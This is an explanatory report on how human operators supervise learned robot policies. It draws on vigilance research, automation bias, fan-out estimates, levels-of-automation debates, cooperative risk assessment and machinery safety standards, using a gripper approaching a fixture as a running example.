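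Counting each category of intervention separately requires longer runs, because each category contains fewer events. Two danger stops in one hour are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 per hour. At the same observed rate, 50 hours would produce about 100 danger stops and narrow the range to 1.6 to 2.4 per hour.

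## How reliable is a person who watches robots for hours?

An operator who has watched a robot work safely for an hour will probably catch fewer dangerous movements than at the start of the shift. Most of the evidence comes from radar, aviation, driving and chemical plants. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, which tested people on a simulated robot arm, notes that earlier research on how much to automate had concentrated on fields such as aviation and medicine. How far findings from these fields apply to people watching learned robot policies depends on how similar the tasks are.

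### The decline of vigilance

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched, even though the observers were well trained and had strong reason to concentrate. At the request of the Royal Air Force, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. People watched a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and had to report an occasional double step. According to the research review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

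Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% of signals to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other.

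Those observers saw about 30 signals an hour. A robot operator might see one hazard a week, and people notice rare signals less often and more slowly than frequent ones. The robot's harmless movements probably make hazards even harder to notice. In the laboratory, observers miss more signals when the events that aren't signals follow each other quickly. Irregular timing also worsens their performance because they can't rest between events. An arm running a VLA hardly pauses, whereas a robot controlled by a language model stops after every command. But many laboratory signals were faint, such as a slightly brighter flash, and an arm swinging towards a glass rack is much easier to notice.

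Researchers still disagree about what gets worse during a long watch. Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to tell signals from harmless events, written d′, from how much evidence the observer wants before responding. Suppose an operator starts a shift by stopping 84% of dangerous movements and 16% of harmless ones. If the operator begins to want more evidence, those figures might fall to 69% and 7%. If d′ drops from 2 to 1 instead, the operator still stops only 69% of dangerous movements, but now stops 31% of harmless ones.

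In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more cautious about reporting signals during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a decline in d′, a measure of how well observers distinguish signals from noise. *The vigilance decrement* reports recent doubts about the decline in d′, partly because many experiments produced so few false reports. It also raises the possibility that observers stop paying attention for a while. A laboratory would need to know which of these affects its operators, because it can reassure cautious operators that a needless stop does little harm, but that won't help operators who have stopped watching the screen.

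Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A robot laboratory could pause the arm for 30 seconds every five minutes, which would take up about a tenth of its running time, and swap operators every half hour.

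### Over-reliance and lost awareness

People also check a machine less once they have learned that it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An operator who labels sample tubes while watching a robot arm is in this position. They also found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

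Parasuraman and Manzey also describe automation bias, in which an imperfect decision aid leads people into errors. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the aid gave no warning. If the monitoring software raises no alarm while a gripper descends on a beaker, an operator who relies on it may not look up. In an error of commission, the person follows bad advice, for example by approving a dangerous command because the language model's note describes a sensible one. Neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and it can affect teams as well as individuals, so adding a second operator may not prevent it either.

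A driving experiment suggests that people are most likely to miss failures that happen at low speed. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) found that drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often did not react when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly. A robot arm that drifts slowly towards a rack could escape notice in the same way, although it would also leave the operator more time to intervene.

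Giving operators the controls now and then can keep them attentive. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, a computer simulation study, treats it as well established that this can prevent complacency. A robot operator could, for example, steer the arm through one whole task every half hour. This would take up some of the robot's working time, and the operator might do the task worse than the policy.

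Even an attentive person needs to know what has been happening before taking over. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what the machine is doing and is likely to do next. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with process control, reports that people who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. It adds that someone who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry must act on minimal information. Later research with an automated navigation aid linked poor situation awareness to slower decisions after the aid failed.

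An operator called to a stuck robot arm may see only a gripper resting on a rack. The camera image won't show that the policy has already tried to insert the tube three times, or that the tube cracked on the second attempt. A replay of the last minute would help, but the operator may not have time to watch it.

### Why a better policy makes the job harder

As a policy improves, risky actions become rarer, which makes them harder to notice and gives the operator less practice handling them. Bainbridge made this argument about process plants, where an experienced operator can move the process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. But manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong, which requires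 more skill than usual.

Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would never have that chance. Robotics may face the same problem. The participants in *Q-OIL* all had experience steering robots remotely, yet their takeovers often left the robot no better off. Someone who has only watched a good policy would presumably do worse.

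Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. Similarly, a jammed robot arm can push harder while its gripper appears to be at rest, which hides the jam from the operator. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail in obvious ways.

A better policy can reduce damage even if the operator gets worse at catching hazards. Suppose a policy causes ten hazards an hour and the operator stops 90% of them, so one an hour gets through. If a new policy causes one hazard every ten hours and the operator, now out of practice, misses half of them, one gets through every 20 hours. Because the operator originally missed only 10%, even a tenfold drop in hazards would keep the total that gets through from rising if the operator missed every one.

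Smaller improvements carry more risk. If the new policy cuts hazards from ten to five an hour, but the operator stops only 70% of them instead of 90%, then 1.5 hazards an hour get through instead of one. The calculation also treats all hazards as equally serious, but those that remain after an improvement could be actions that a competent robot carries out smoothly, such as putting a power bank on a cooktop.

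Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in. But she argued that only a reliable automatic response is enough for failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the plant. A robot arm that is about to hit something will do so well within a few seconds.

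### Training at an air-separation plant

*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident at a Chinese plant in which people noticed a fault late and then handled it badly. The plant separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon for a steel company. Operators were supervising an automatic controller while it changed the plant's output. An engineer's calibration had made an important sensor read about 2.6% too low, so the controller made the wrong adjustments.

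The operators didn't understand the odd behaviour at first. They switched the controller off only when a blockage indicator fell to 97% and set off an alarm. Their manual control was then so slow and inefficient that the indicator dropped below 92%, the level at which the plant must stop production. The accident lasted six hours and disrupted steelmaking downstream.

Yang and colleagues responded with training software based on a similar controller. The software demonstrates a change of output, shares the controls with the trainee, gives advice on request and takes over if the trainee gets stuck. In a final mode, it chooses at random among nine faulty ways of running the plant and one correct way, and the trainee has to decide whether to leave it in control. The faults include wrong targets, badly coordinated adjustments and false sensor readings like the one in the accident. Including the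 correct way is sensible, because otherwise the trainee could pass by always taking over.

The experiment compared just two novices, one taught by the software and the other by the plant's chief operator. Both took 27 examinations that required them to change the plant's simulated output by hand. Over the last six, the novice taught by the software averaged 91.7 points out of 100 and the other 85.3. The researchers then made the controller fail during three test tasks. The novice taught by the software took over earlier and scored higher.

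The researchers left the faulty mode out of the training comparison and used it as the test, so the result doesn't prove that practice with a faulty controller helps. The software had taught the first novice with a controller that worked. Yang and colleagues suggest that this person knew the controller's normal behaviour and so recognised strange behaviour sooner. With only one person taught by each method, the gap may also reflect a difference between the two people.

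The plant also reacts much more slowly than a robot. The shortest delay between a wrong decision and a takeover was 114 seconds, because a bad adjustment takes time to show up in the readings. A robot arm can break a glass tube in under a second. The study probably implies that robot operators should watch many successful runs before they supervise a policy, so that they know what normal movement looks like.

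Separate evidence supports having operators practise on faults. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests, even when signals had become rare. Bainbridge warns against making the working system fail more often to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. Practice faults therefore belong in a simulator or recorded video. Recordings would train operators to recognise a hazard, but they would need a simulator or a real arm to practise steering out of one.

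### Several robots per operator

Companies would like one person to look after many robots. Fan-out is the number of robots that a single operator can handle, and a simple estimate is

F = (N + I) / I

where N is how long a robot can run acceptably without attention and I is how long the operator needs to help it. If a robot runs for 117 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, F is 40. That is a ceiling, because it assumes that the robots never need help at the same moment and that the operator moves between them instantly and never rests.

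Suppose the operator has 20 such robots, each needing three minutes of help every two hours. Together they need 60 minutes of help in every 120. If a sudden hazard is equally likely at any moment, then about half the time it will occur while the operator is helping another robot, with a minute and a half of that job left on average.

Ordinary requests for help also have to queue. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time, the average wait is roughly

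w = ρ × I / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. Here that gives 1.5 minutes. The formula slightly overstates the wait, because a robot that is already waiting can't make another request. With ten more robots, the operator would be busy about three-quarters of the time, and the average wait would more than double.

If several robots need help at once, someone or something has to decide which to help first. Fleet-DAgger (Hoque et al., 2022) was an early method for doing this with learned policies. It repeatedly scores every robot by how much it seems to need a person, for instance because its policy is uncertain or likely to fail. It then assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores, and the others continue without help.

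Allocating scarce attention by score works better than a fixed rota, as long as the scores are right. A policy that has high confidence in a wrong action may get a low score just before it drives the arm into a fixture. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Genie Centurion*, also point out that researchers had not verified Fleet-DAgger on complex real-world tasks, such as those that need two arms, many steps or high precision.

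It is less clear how well a person can watch several robots without such software. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people monitored three displays at once and their performance fell from the first signal. In other experiments, with 6 to 36 signal sources, performance fell little or not at all over several hours, but people missed many signals throughout. The review offers no settled explanation for the difference.

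### Genie Centurion's two robots

The robot maker AgiBot developed Genie Centurion, a system for collecting training data. At first, one operator watches one robot continuously and intervenes as soon as anything goes wrong. As the policy improves, software takes over much of the watching so that the operator can look after more than one robot. The operator steers the arms with virtual-reality controllers and can press a button to return the robot to a position from the last three seconds.

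The software, called the Task Sentinel, is a vision-language model that judges from the current image whether the robot has completed the step it is on. Wang and colleagues trained it by marking the last second of every successful step as complete and all other images as incomplete. If the robot hasn't completed the step within a set time, the robot stops and waits for the operator. The researchers chose to detect completion rather than failure because failures take many forms and change as the policy improves, whereas a completed step always looks much the same.

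One operator supervised two robots making sandwiches, in tests of policies with three different success rates. The efficiency score is twice the share of recorded time in which the robots weren't waiting for the operator, so 2.0 would mean they never waited.

| Policy's success rate | Share of time under intervention | Share of time spent waiting | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47% | 7.2% | 1.86 |
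| 60% | 39% | 4.8% | 1.90 |
| 80% | 27% | 3.8% | 1.92 |

These scores look close to perfect, but the operator had little time to spare. Wang and colleagues define the intervention rate as a share of recorded frames. If that definition applies to this test, two robots that each need a person 47% of the time keep the operator busy 94% of the time, which leaves too little time for a third. Even with the best policy, the operator would have been busy 54% of the time and could have handled at most three robots.

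The efficiency score measures waiting, so it is a poor measure of safety. If one robot hit the table while the operator was helping the other, the score would not change unless the robot then stopped to request help. The time limit can also miss unsafe actions or detect them late. A robot that knocks over a glass but still puts the ham on the bread in time triggers no request, and one that pushes against the table may keep pushing until the time runs out.

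### Remote help for stalls and collisions

Commercial robot companies, such as the warehouse firm Ultra, already use remote staff. Ultra's order-packing robot had a shift that was 96.4% autonomous. If the remaining 3.6% is a share of time, one person could in theory look after 27 such robots, or about 14 while staying busy half the time. But if each robot needed 200 five-second corrections over the shift, an operator with 14 robots would get a new request every ten seconds. Spending another five seconds on each request to see what had gone wrong would leave the operator no free time.

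Weave's laundry folding and 1X's bookable supervision both suit a remote operator. A badly folded shirt can wait until someone fixes it, and during a booked session the operator can presumably concentrate on one robot. The published figures from 2025 and 2026 describe how much help robots needed, but not how many dangerous movements the remote staff missed.

A stalled robot can usually wait. In the example with 20 robots, a wait of a minute and a half reduces output slightly. The stall also lasts long enough for the operator to notice it or for a timer to set off an alarm. In laboratory experiments, people detect a signal more reliably the longer it lasts, up to about four seconds.

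A collision gives much less warning. Suppose a free operator looks at each of the 20 camera feeds for two seconds in turn, so a full round takes 40 seconds. If a dangerous movement is visible for one second before impact, the chance that the operator sees any of it is (2 + 1)/40, or 7.5%. Since the operator is busy half the time, the chance drops below 4%. In many of those cases the operator would see only the last fraction of a second, which is too short to react.

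An alarm would direct the operator to the right feed but might not save enough time. If the operator takes five seconds to switch feeds and understand the scene, an arm moving at only 10 centimetres per second will have travelled half a metre. Remotely supervised robots therefore need to be able to stop themselves when a collision is imminent. The operator then has time to work out how to free the arm or whether to end the attempt.

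Some stalls are also urgent, because a jammed arm may keep pressing until help arrives. If help could take as long as *AutoEval* assumed it would at night, the robot should relieve the pressure before calling for help, unless that would make it drop what it is holding.

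## How does human-machine cooperation research divide risk assessment?

Stopping a robot before it does damage takes five steps: noticing the movement, judging how likely it is to cause damage, judging how bad the damage would be, deciding what to do, and acting. A person standing beside the robot does all five almost at once. When software takes over some of them, everyone needs to know which, because otherwise each side may leave a step to the other.

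For example, an arm might be lowering its gripper towards a fixture, a steel block that holds a part in place. If the policy has set a target 20 millimetres below the top of the block, the gripper is about to press into the block. An observer needs to see the gripper or its planned path to notice this. The likelihood of damage depends partly on whether the next action chunk will raise the target. The severity depends on how hard the controller pushes, how strong the fingers are and what the fixture is holding.

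Software can estimate likelihood without knowing anything about severity. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, proposes that humanoid robots estimate the chance of an accident from warning signs, such as a slipping foot or a sudden twist of the torso. The formula is

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

where m is the number of different kinds of warning sign, q is how often they have appeared within a short period, and a, b and c are settings. If a and b are 2 and c is 1, a single sign gives a probability of 7.5%, and three different signs give 84%. Wen collected 126 events from papers, industrial reports and online videos. In about 73% of the accidents, two or more signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

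The formula has no term for severity. An 84% chance of ruining a €5 foam block is an expected loss of about €4, while a 7.5% chance of ruining a €20,000 gripper is an expected loss of €1,500. Software that stops the robot only when the chance of damage exceeds 50% would step in for the foam block but not for the gripper. The operator may know what each object is worth but be unable to estimate the chance of a collision, so it makes sense for the operator and the software to share the assessment.

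### Levels and stages

The best-known description of such a division is the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their arms. At level 1 the person decides everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6, in the wording that later became standard, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it tells the person afterwards, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

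An operator who approves each of a language model's commands is working at level 5, and one who has a limited time to veto them is at level 6. The scale fits less neatly when an operator watches a VLA with a hand on the stop button, because it covers what happens before and after an action, and much of this operator's work happens during it. The robot acts without approval, as at level 7, but the operator can stop a movement partway through.

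Level 6 also doesn't specify which action the operator can veto. The robot might lower its gripper unless the operator objects, in which case the gripper can be damaged if the operator is distracted. Software could instead halt the arm unless the operator objects, so that a distracted operator loses only a few seconds of work. This second arrangement protects equipment much better, as long as the arm can safely hold still.

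In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, a robot might collect and analyse camera images by itself but leave the decision to a person. To choose the levels, a designer first considers the effects on the person, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill. The designer then considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

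This model places both likelihood and severity in the analysis stage, so a designer who labels that stage "automated" may overlook that the software estimates only one of them.

*Resilience of a human-robot system using adjustable autonomy and human-robot collaborative control* (Zieba, Polet and colleagues, 2009) applied the four stages to ground robots. In manual mode the person performs every stage, and in fully autonomous mode the robot does. In the mode between them, the robot gathers the information and carries out the action, while the person analyses and decides with the robot's help. An operator in this mode depends on the robot's sensors, so if the camera doesn't show the gap between gripper and fixture, the operator has to judge the risk without seeing it.

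Zieba and colleagues also argue that the operator should not be the only one allowed to change the mode, because the operator may be busy or lack the necessary information. The risk to equipment depends on the direction of the change. A robot that hands a decision back to a person and waits will usually lose only time, but one that takes over a decision because the operator hasn't answered may press the gripper into the fixture with nobody watching.

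### Working together on one movement

Levels and stages describe how much each side does, but research on human-machine cooperation also examines how the person and the machine affect each other while they work. In 1998, Patrick Millot and Marie-Pierre Lemoine distinguished vertical from horizontal cooperation. In vertical cooperation, the person is responsible for the whole process and the software only advises. In horizontal cooperation, both can act on the process, and they divide the tasks. When the arm is near the fixture, software in vertical cooperation displays a warning and the operator stops the arm. In horizontal cooperation, the software could also stop it.

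Other researchers use "vertical" and "horizontal" differently. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) mentions a usage in which vertical cooperation is between one person and one machine, and horizontal cooperation is between several such pairs.

The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc described cooperation as managing interference. Two agents interfere with each other when one's actions affect the other's goals, for better or worse. They cooperate when each tries to manage this interference to make the other's work or the common task easier. An operator who stops the gripper above the fixture interferes with the policy for a good reason. But the stop doesn't fix what prompted it, so the policy may move the gripper toward the fixture again when it resumes.

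Flemisch and colleagues report that Loiselet and Hoc (2001) distinguished cooperation in action, cooperation in planning, and "meta-cooperation", which concerns the working relationship itself. Stopping a robot's gripper is cooperation in action. Agreeing that its arm will approach a fixture from the left is cooperation in planning. Deciding that the operator will do all the insertions, because the policy keeps failing at them, is meta-cooperation. Most interventions described so far in robot trials are cooperation in action, so the operator has to repeat them.

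Pacaux-Lemoine (Millot's co-author, under her later name) and others distinguish two sets of skills that each agent needs. Know-how-to-operate is the ability to control part of the process. Know-how-to-cooperate is the ability to work with another agent, which requires some idea of that agent's abilities and intentions. A VLA may be good at picking up parts but have no know-how-to-cooperate. Such a VLA doesn't detect that the operator has looked away, so it won't slow down near the fixture while the operator isn't watching.

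*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes estimating an operator's mental workload from physiological and behavioural measurements, so that the machine can detect when the person is in difficulty and adapt. For example, a robot could keep away from fragile objects while its operator was overloaded. It would also need to judge the operator's state correctly, since a calm person may have missed the danger.

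Pacaux-Lemoine's third element is the common work space, an interface through which the human and the machine follow the situation and each other's current and planned activity. It may use images, sound or touch. Jiang and colleagues' preview headset provides only half of this, because it shows the operator what the policy plans to do but gives the policy no information about the operator's concerns. If the operator could mark the fixture as fragile and the robot's software used that mark to limit its force, the machine would have the operator's judgment of severity before the arm reached the fixture.

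### Authority and ability

An operator may have the authority to stop a robot but be unable to do so in time. In a 2012 paper, Flemisch and others connected ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability makes control possible, authority permits it, and responsibility gives the agent a reason to exercise it. They argued that an agent shouldn't have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. Flemisch and colleagues repeated part of this in 2019, saying that an agent should have authority before it takes control.

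Having one person monitor 20 robots on a screen breaks this rule. The employer may have given that person full authority to stop any arm and responsibility for any damage, but an operator who is watching another robot when a gripper comes down on a fixture lacks the ability to stop it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the spread of jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The employer can restore the balance by giving the operator fewer robots, or accept that the engineers who set the automatic limits are responsible for fast collisions.

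The same mismatch can occur in the machine. Zieba and colleagues distinguish between a robot's skill, its capacity in the current situation and its authorisation. An arm with a force sensor has the skill to detect contact with a fixture, but loses the capacity if the sensor fails. Even with a working sensor, it may lack authorisation to stop because an engineer has set the software only to warn the operator. An accident investigator would want to know which of these was missing, since a new sensor won't help if the software had no permission to act on the old one.

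How control passes between the person and the machine also affects what the operator can do. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish shared control, in which person and machine act at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. They treat supervision as a form of traded control. In driving studies, supervisors taking back control spend most of the delay working out what is happening rather than moving their hands or feet.

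In haptic shared control, the person and the machine act through the same physical controls, so the person feels what the machine is doing. An operator holding a control linked to the arm in this way could feel the arm start to press on the fixture, which a camera would hardly show. But the operator has to hold the control all the time, which rules out supervising many robots and may be tiring over a long shift.

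### Who assesses the gripper and the fixture?

The table applies these ideas to the gripper above the fixture. In the first two arrangements, the operator sees a preview of the movement. In the third, software monitors the arm and warns the operator. In the fourth, software stops the arm when the measured force passes a fixed limit.

| Step | Operator approves each movement | Robot moves unless vetoed | Software warns, operator decides | Software stops the arm |
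|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | Operator | Operator, before time runs out | Software | Software, after contact |
| Judge likelihood | Operator | Operator | Software | Engineer, in advance |
| Judge severity | Operator | Operator | Operator | Engineer, in advance |
| Decide | Operator | Operator, or the policy by default | Operator | Software, by a fixed rule |
| Act | Robot moves only if approved | Operator cancels, or robot moves | Operator presses stop | Software |

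The third arrangement seems the most natural division because software can monitor continuously without tiring and the operator knows what things are worth. It works only if the warning comes early. A gripper 5 centimetres above the fixture and descending at 10 centimetres per second will touch it in half a second, about as long as a surprised person takes just to press a button. Unless the software can predict further ahead, the operator will judge the severity only after the contact.

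Under the fourth arrangement, an engineer judges severity in advance by choosing the force limit, so nobody has to judge it at that moment. A limit of 50 newtons may be reasonable when the engineer sets it for a steel fixture and strong metal fingers. If a technician later puts a thin glass tube in the fixture, the software doesn't detect the change and the limit stays at 50 newtons, even though the tube may break well below that.

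A sensible combination would have the operator judge severity before the task begins. The operator could mark the tube as fragile, and the software could then lower its force limit around the tube and stop the arm without waiting for a person. If the software stopped the arm too often, the operator could look at the scene and raise the limit while the arm was at rest. This approach uses the operator's knowledge without requiring a fast reaction, but someone has to remember to mark each new tube.

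### One person, an assistant and two robots

*Cooperation* describes a team that researchers in Valenciennes built, intended for dangerous work such as search and rescue. It consists of one person, two robots and an "intelligent assistant system", a separate piece of software that helps the person work with the robots. The robots can go where people shouldn't, and the person has the broader knowledge and experience to deal with unforeseen events. The researchers analysed what each member could do, and how well it could cooperate, in each phase of the task. They used this analysis to design four levels of cooperation, all of which they implemented.

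The study presents this as a proof of concept and reports that the assistant improved cooperation and efficiency. That is encouraging for putting a third party between operator and robot, but greater efficiency doesn't imply fewer broken grippers. A team could finish sooner because the assistant filters out warnings, including a few that the operator needed.

In a laboratory, this assistant would be most useful when the two robots need attention at once. For example, the operator might be freeing one arm while the other lowers its gripper towards the fixture. The assistant could interrupt the operator, stop the second arm or signal it to wait. Interrupting is the worst choice if the first arm is holding something fragile. The designer therefore has to decide in advance whether the assistant may stop a robot without the operator's approval.

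Zieba and colleagues, also in Valenciennes, proposed a way to measure how well such a team catches its own mistakes. Their recovery rate is

PR = (RE_HR + RE_HH + RE_RR + RE_RH) / (E_H + E_R)

where E_H and E_R are the numbers of errors made by the human and by the robot. In each RE term, the first letter shows who made the error and the second shows who recovered it. RE_RH is therefore the number of robot errors that the human recovered.

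Suppose that in one shift the operator makes 10 errors and the robot makes 40. The operator corrects 3 of their own errors, and the robot corrects another 4 of them. The robot corrects 18 of its own errors, and the operator corrects another 10 of them. The team has then corrected 35 of 50 errors, or 70%. The separate terms are more informative than the total because they show that the operator corrected 10 of the 22 errors the robot left uncorrected, or 45%.

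Unlike the intervention rate, this measure accounts for errors that nobody caught. To use it, a laboratory has to find those errors, for example by reviewing video after the shift. The formula also weights all errors equally, so a missed screw counts as much as a gripper driven into a fixture. A recovery counts even if the gripper's fingers have already bent. A laboratory concerned about equipment should calculate the rate for hazards alone and count only recoveries that came before the damage.

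### Assessing hazards before the robot moves

People and software can also examine the risks together in advance, when nobody has to react in half a second. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) adapts red teaming, a practice from the military and computer security in which one group looks for weaknesses in another group's plan. Here the plan is a model of the situations the robot can be in and the actions it can take.

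Each round has three parts. In the first, software lists what could happen when the robot takes each action in each situation. For the fixture, one entry might be "gripper above fixture; lower gripper; gripper pressing on fixture". The second part examines the model's assumptions, which might include that the fixture is where the map shows it and that the gripper will have stopped at the surface once the movement ends. In the third, software presents the team with broader questions, such as whether independent sources describe failures in this kind of work. The team revises the model after each part.

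In the experiments, a chatbot with scripted questions played the challenger. ChatGPT proposed the changes, and one of the researchers narrowed its suggestions to between two and five at each step. ChatGPT produced many ideas but often had trouble turning them into usable changes. Sheetz and colleagues argue that a person has to take part because software alone shouldn't make moral judgments that may affect human safety. A person also has to decide that a one-off sample matters more than a gripper finger before the software can protect the sample.

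The researchers carried out five rounds for each of eight settings, including a lunar habitat, household cleaning and a nuclear attack borrowed from a film. They then ran ordinary planning software on 50 tasks per setting, each starting with a random selection of failures. Across all versions of the models, the software found a plan that dealt with the failures and reached the goal in 350 of 400 tasks (87.5%). Success rates ranged from 64% for the nuclear attack to 100% for household assembly and repairs. In a longer test with a team of robots on Mars, the gains levelled off at about the sixth round.

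These plans are sequences of named actions, such as "move slowly" or "ask for help", so a successful plan doesn't show that the arm's elbow will clear the fixture. Sheetz and colleagues also ran 12 trials on physical robots. When a robot detected a hazard, a model trained on what the team had learned chose the response. In one trial, the humanoid Valkyrie asked for supervision because it might hit a table, which is close to the desired behavior for an arm above a fixture.

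The robots responded appropriately in 10 of the 12 trials. Valkyrie succeeded in three of five, and a second robot, in a mock lunar habitat, succeeded in all seven. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. In both failures, the lighting changed how colours appeared to the camera, and the software missed a hazard for which the team had prepared a response. Red teaming can therefore help with judging and deciding, but the robot still needs sensing that works in the conditions it encounters.

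### The dispute over levels of automation

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a debate about whether levels of automation are useful to designers. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop one scale of these levels, wanted to keep them and make them more detailed. Kaber (2019), *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, summarises his proposal. Designers would get a description of how people respond to each level, including their performance, workload and awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

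In an experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber found that people and software did significantly worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone. If that also holds for robots, a person and a robot together may not judge the risk to a fixture better than one of them would alone.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that after some 65 years the approach still couldn't predict what happens in complex work. The main evidence for it was a 2014 analysis that combined 18 experiments, but only four had used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these four and added their own study with licensed nuclear operators. The correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was zero in three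 of the five studies, 1 in another and −0.816 in the remaining one.

This is a serious objection, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. The method ranked results as different only if the difference was statistically significant, so a small study could get a zero because it had too few participants to detect an effect. The fifth study was also unpublished at the time. Jamieson and Skraaning later tested a related prediction, that people cope worse with a failure the more they had left to the automation, and did not find the effect among trained professionals. Their result is still disputed because critics blame the study's methods.

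Practical experience also counted against the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report written for the American aviation regulator that found several airlines had written policies with rigidly defined levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in different combinations, which don't form an ordered series of levels. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful and nobody said yes.

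A robot arm has the same problem as the cockpit. A policy chooses the target, a planner may choose the path, a boundary limits the workspace, and a force limit or a person can stop the arm. Calling the whole arrangement "level 6" does not specify which of these will act before the gripper presses into the fixture.

The replies in the journal were divided. By Kaber's account, Endsley thought the levels useful but wanted a broader model that included the interface and how people monitor the system. Wickens wanted to improve the scales so they could explain sudden changes in people's responses. Cummings thought the levels were useful in design only for classification. Miller argued that they leave out details of how people and machines negotiate who does what. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the original scale, doubted that a science of dividing work between people and machines was possible. EE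 World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as calling it perhaps "an unachievable objective" and expecting design to keep relying largely on experience and trial and error.

Naikar's reply is probably the most useful for robot operators. She pointed out that a level shows who does a task but not who else could do it. Near a fixture, this overlap protects the gripper, because if the operator and the force limit can both stop the arm, either can fail without causing damage. For each hazard, a designer could list everyone and everything able to stop it in time. Hazards with one entry or none would need attention first.

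As a compromise, Kaber later proposed using levels early in a project to sketch possible divisions of work, and other methods for the detailed design and testing. *Levels of automation vs. human-machine cooperation* combines the approaches differently, using a model of cooperation to choose suitable levels for people working with robots. Both proposals seem reasonable. Designers can use the scales to describe options such as approval and veto, but the evidence is too weak to predict how many grippers will be damaged at a given level.

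Kaber's worry about cars resembles Bainbridge's about process plants. If automation handles the frequent, minor hazards, drivers may lose the skill to manage moderate ones before automation can handle them. The same could happen to operators in a laboratory if software corrected every light contact with the fixture and called them only when the arm was about to wreck the fixture.

### What standards and law require

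In safety standards, most of the assessment happens before the robot runs. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment of machinery, the designer defines how the machine will be used, identifies the hazards, estimates the severity and probability of harm, and decides whether to reduce the risk. The designer should first try to remove a hazard by changing the design, then add protective measures, and finally tell users about any remaining risk.

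However, ISO 12100 defines harm as injury or damage to health and doesn't cover damage to property. If the arm can bend its own fingers on the fixture without endangering anyone, the standard doesn't require the designer to do anything about it. The equipment's owner has to assess that risk separately, and could use the same steps with repair costs and lost time in place of injuries.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, divides the work further, with one part for the robot and another for the complete application, including the cell around it. The manufacturer knows how hard the arm can push, while the company that installs it knows where the fixture is. Neither can list every movement a learned policy might command, but they can set limits on the arm's speed, force and range that hold whatever the policy does.

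An emergency stop only supplements other protection, so a designer who finds that a robot arm could crush someone's hand against a fixture can't rely on the operator's stop button alone to address that risk.

The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, gives human supervisors a more explicit role. It requires a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery where relevant. The supervisor must receive information remotely, including alerts to current or imminent dangerous situations. The supervisor may use the function to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position and state, but not to steer it through its ordinary work. The machine must not operate unless the function is active.

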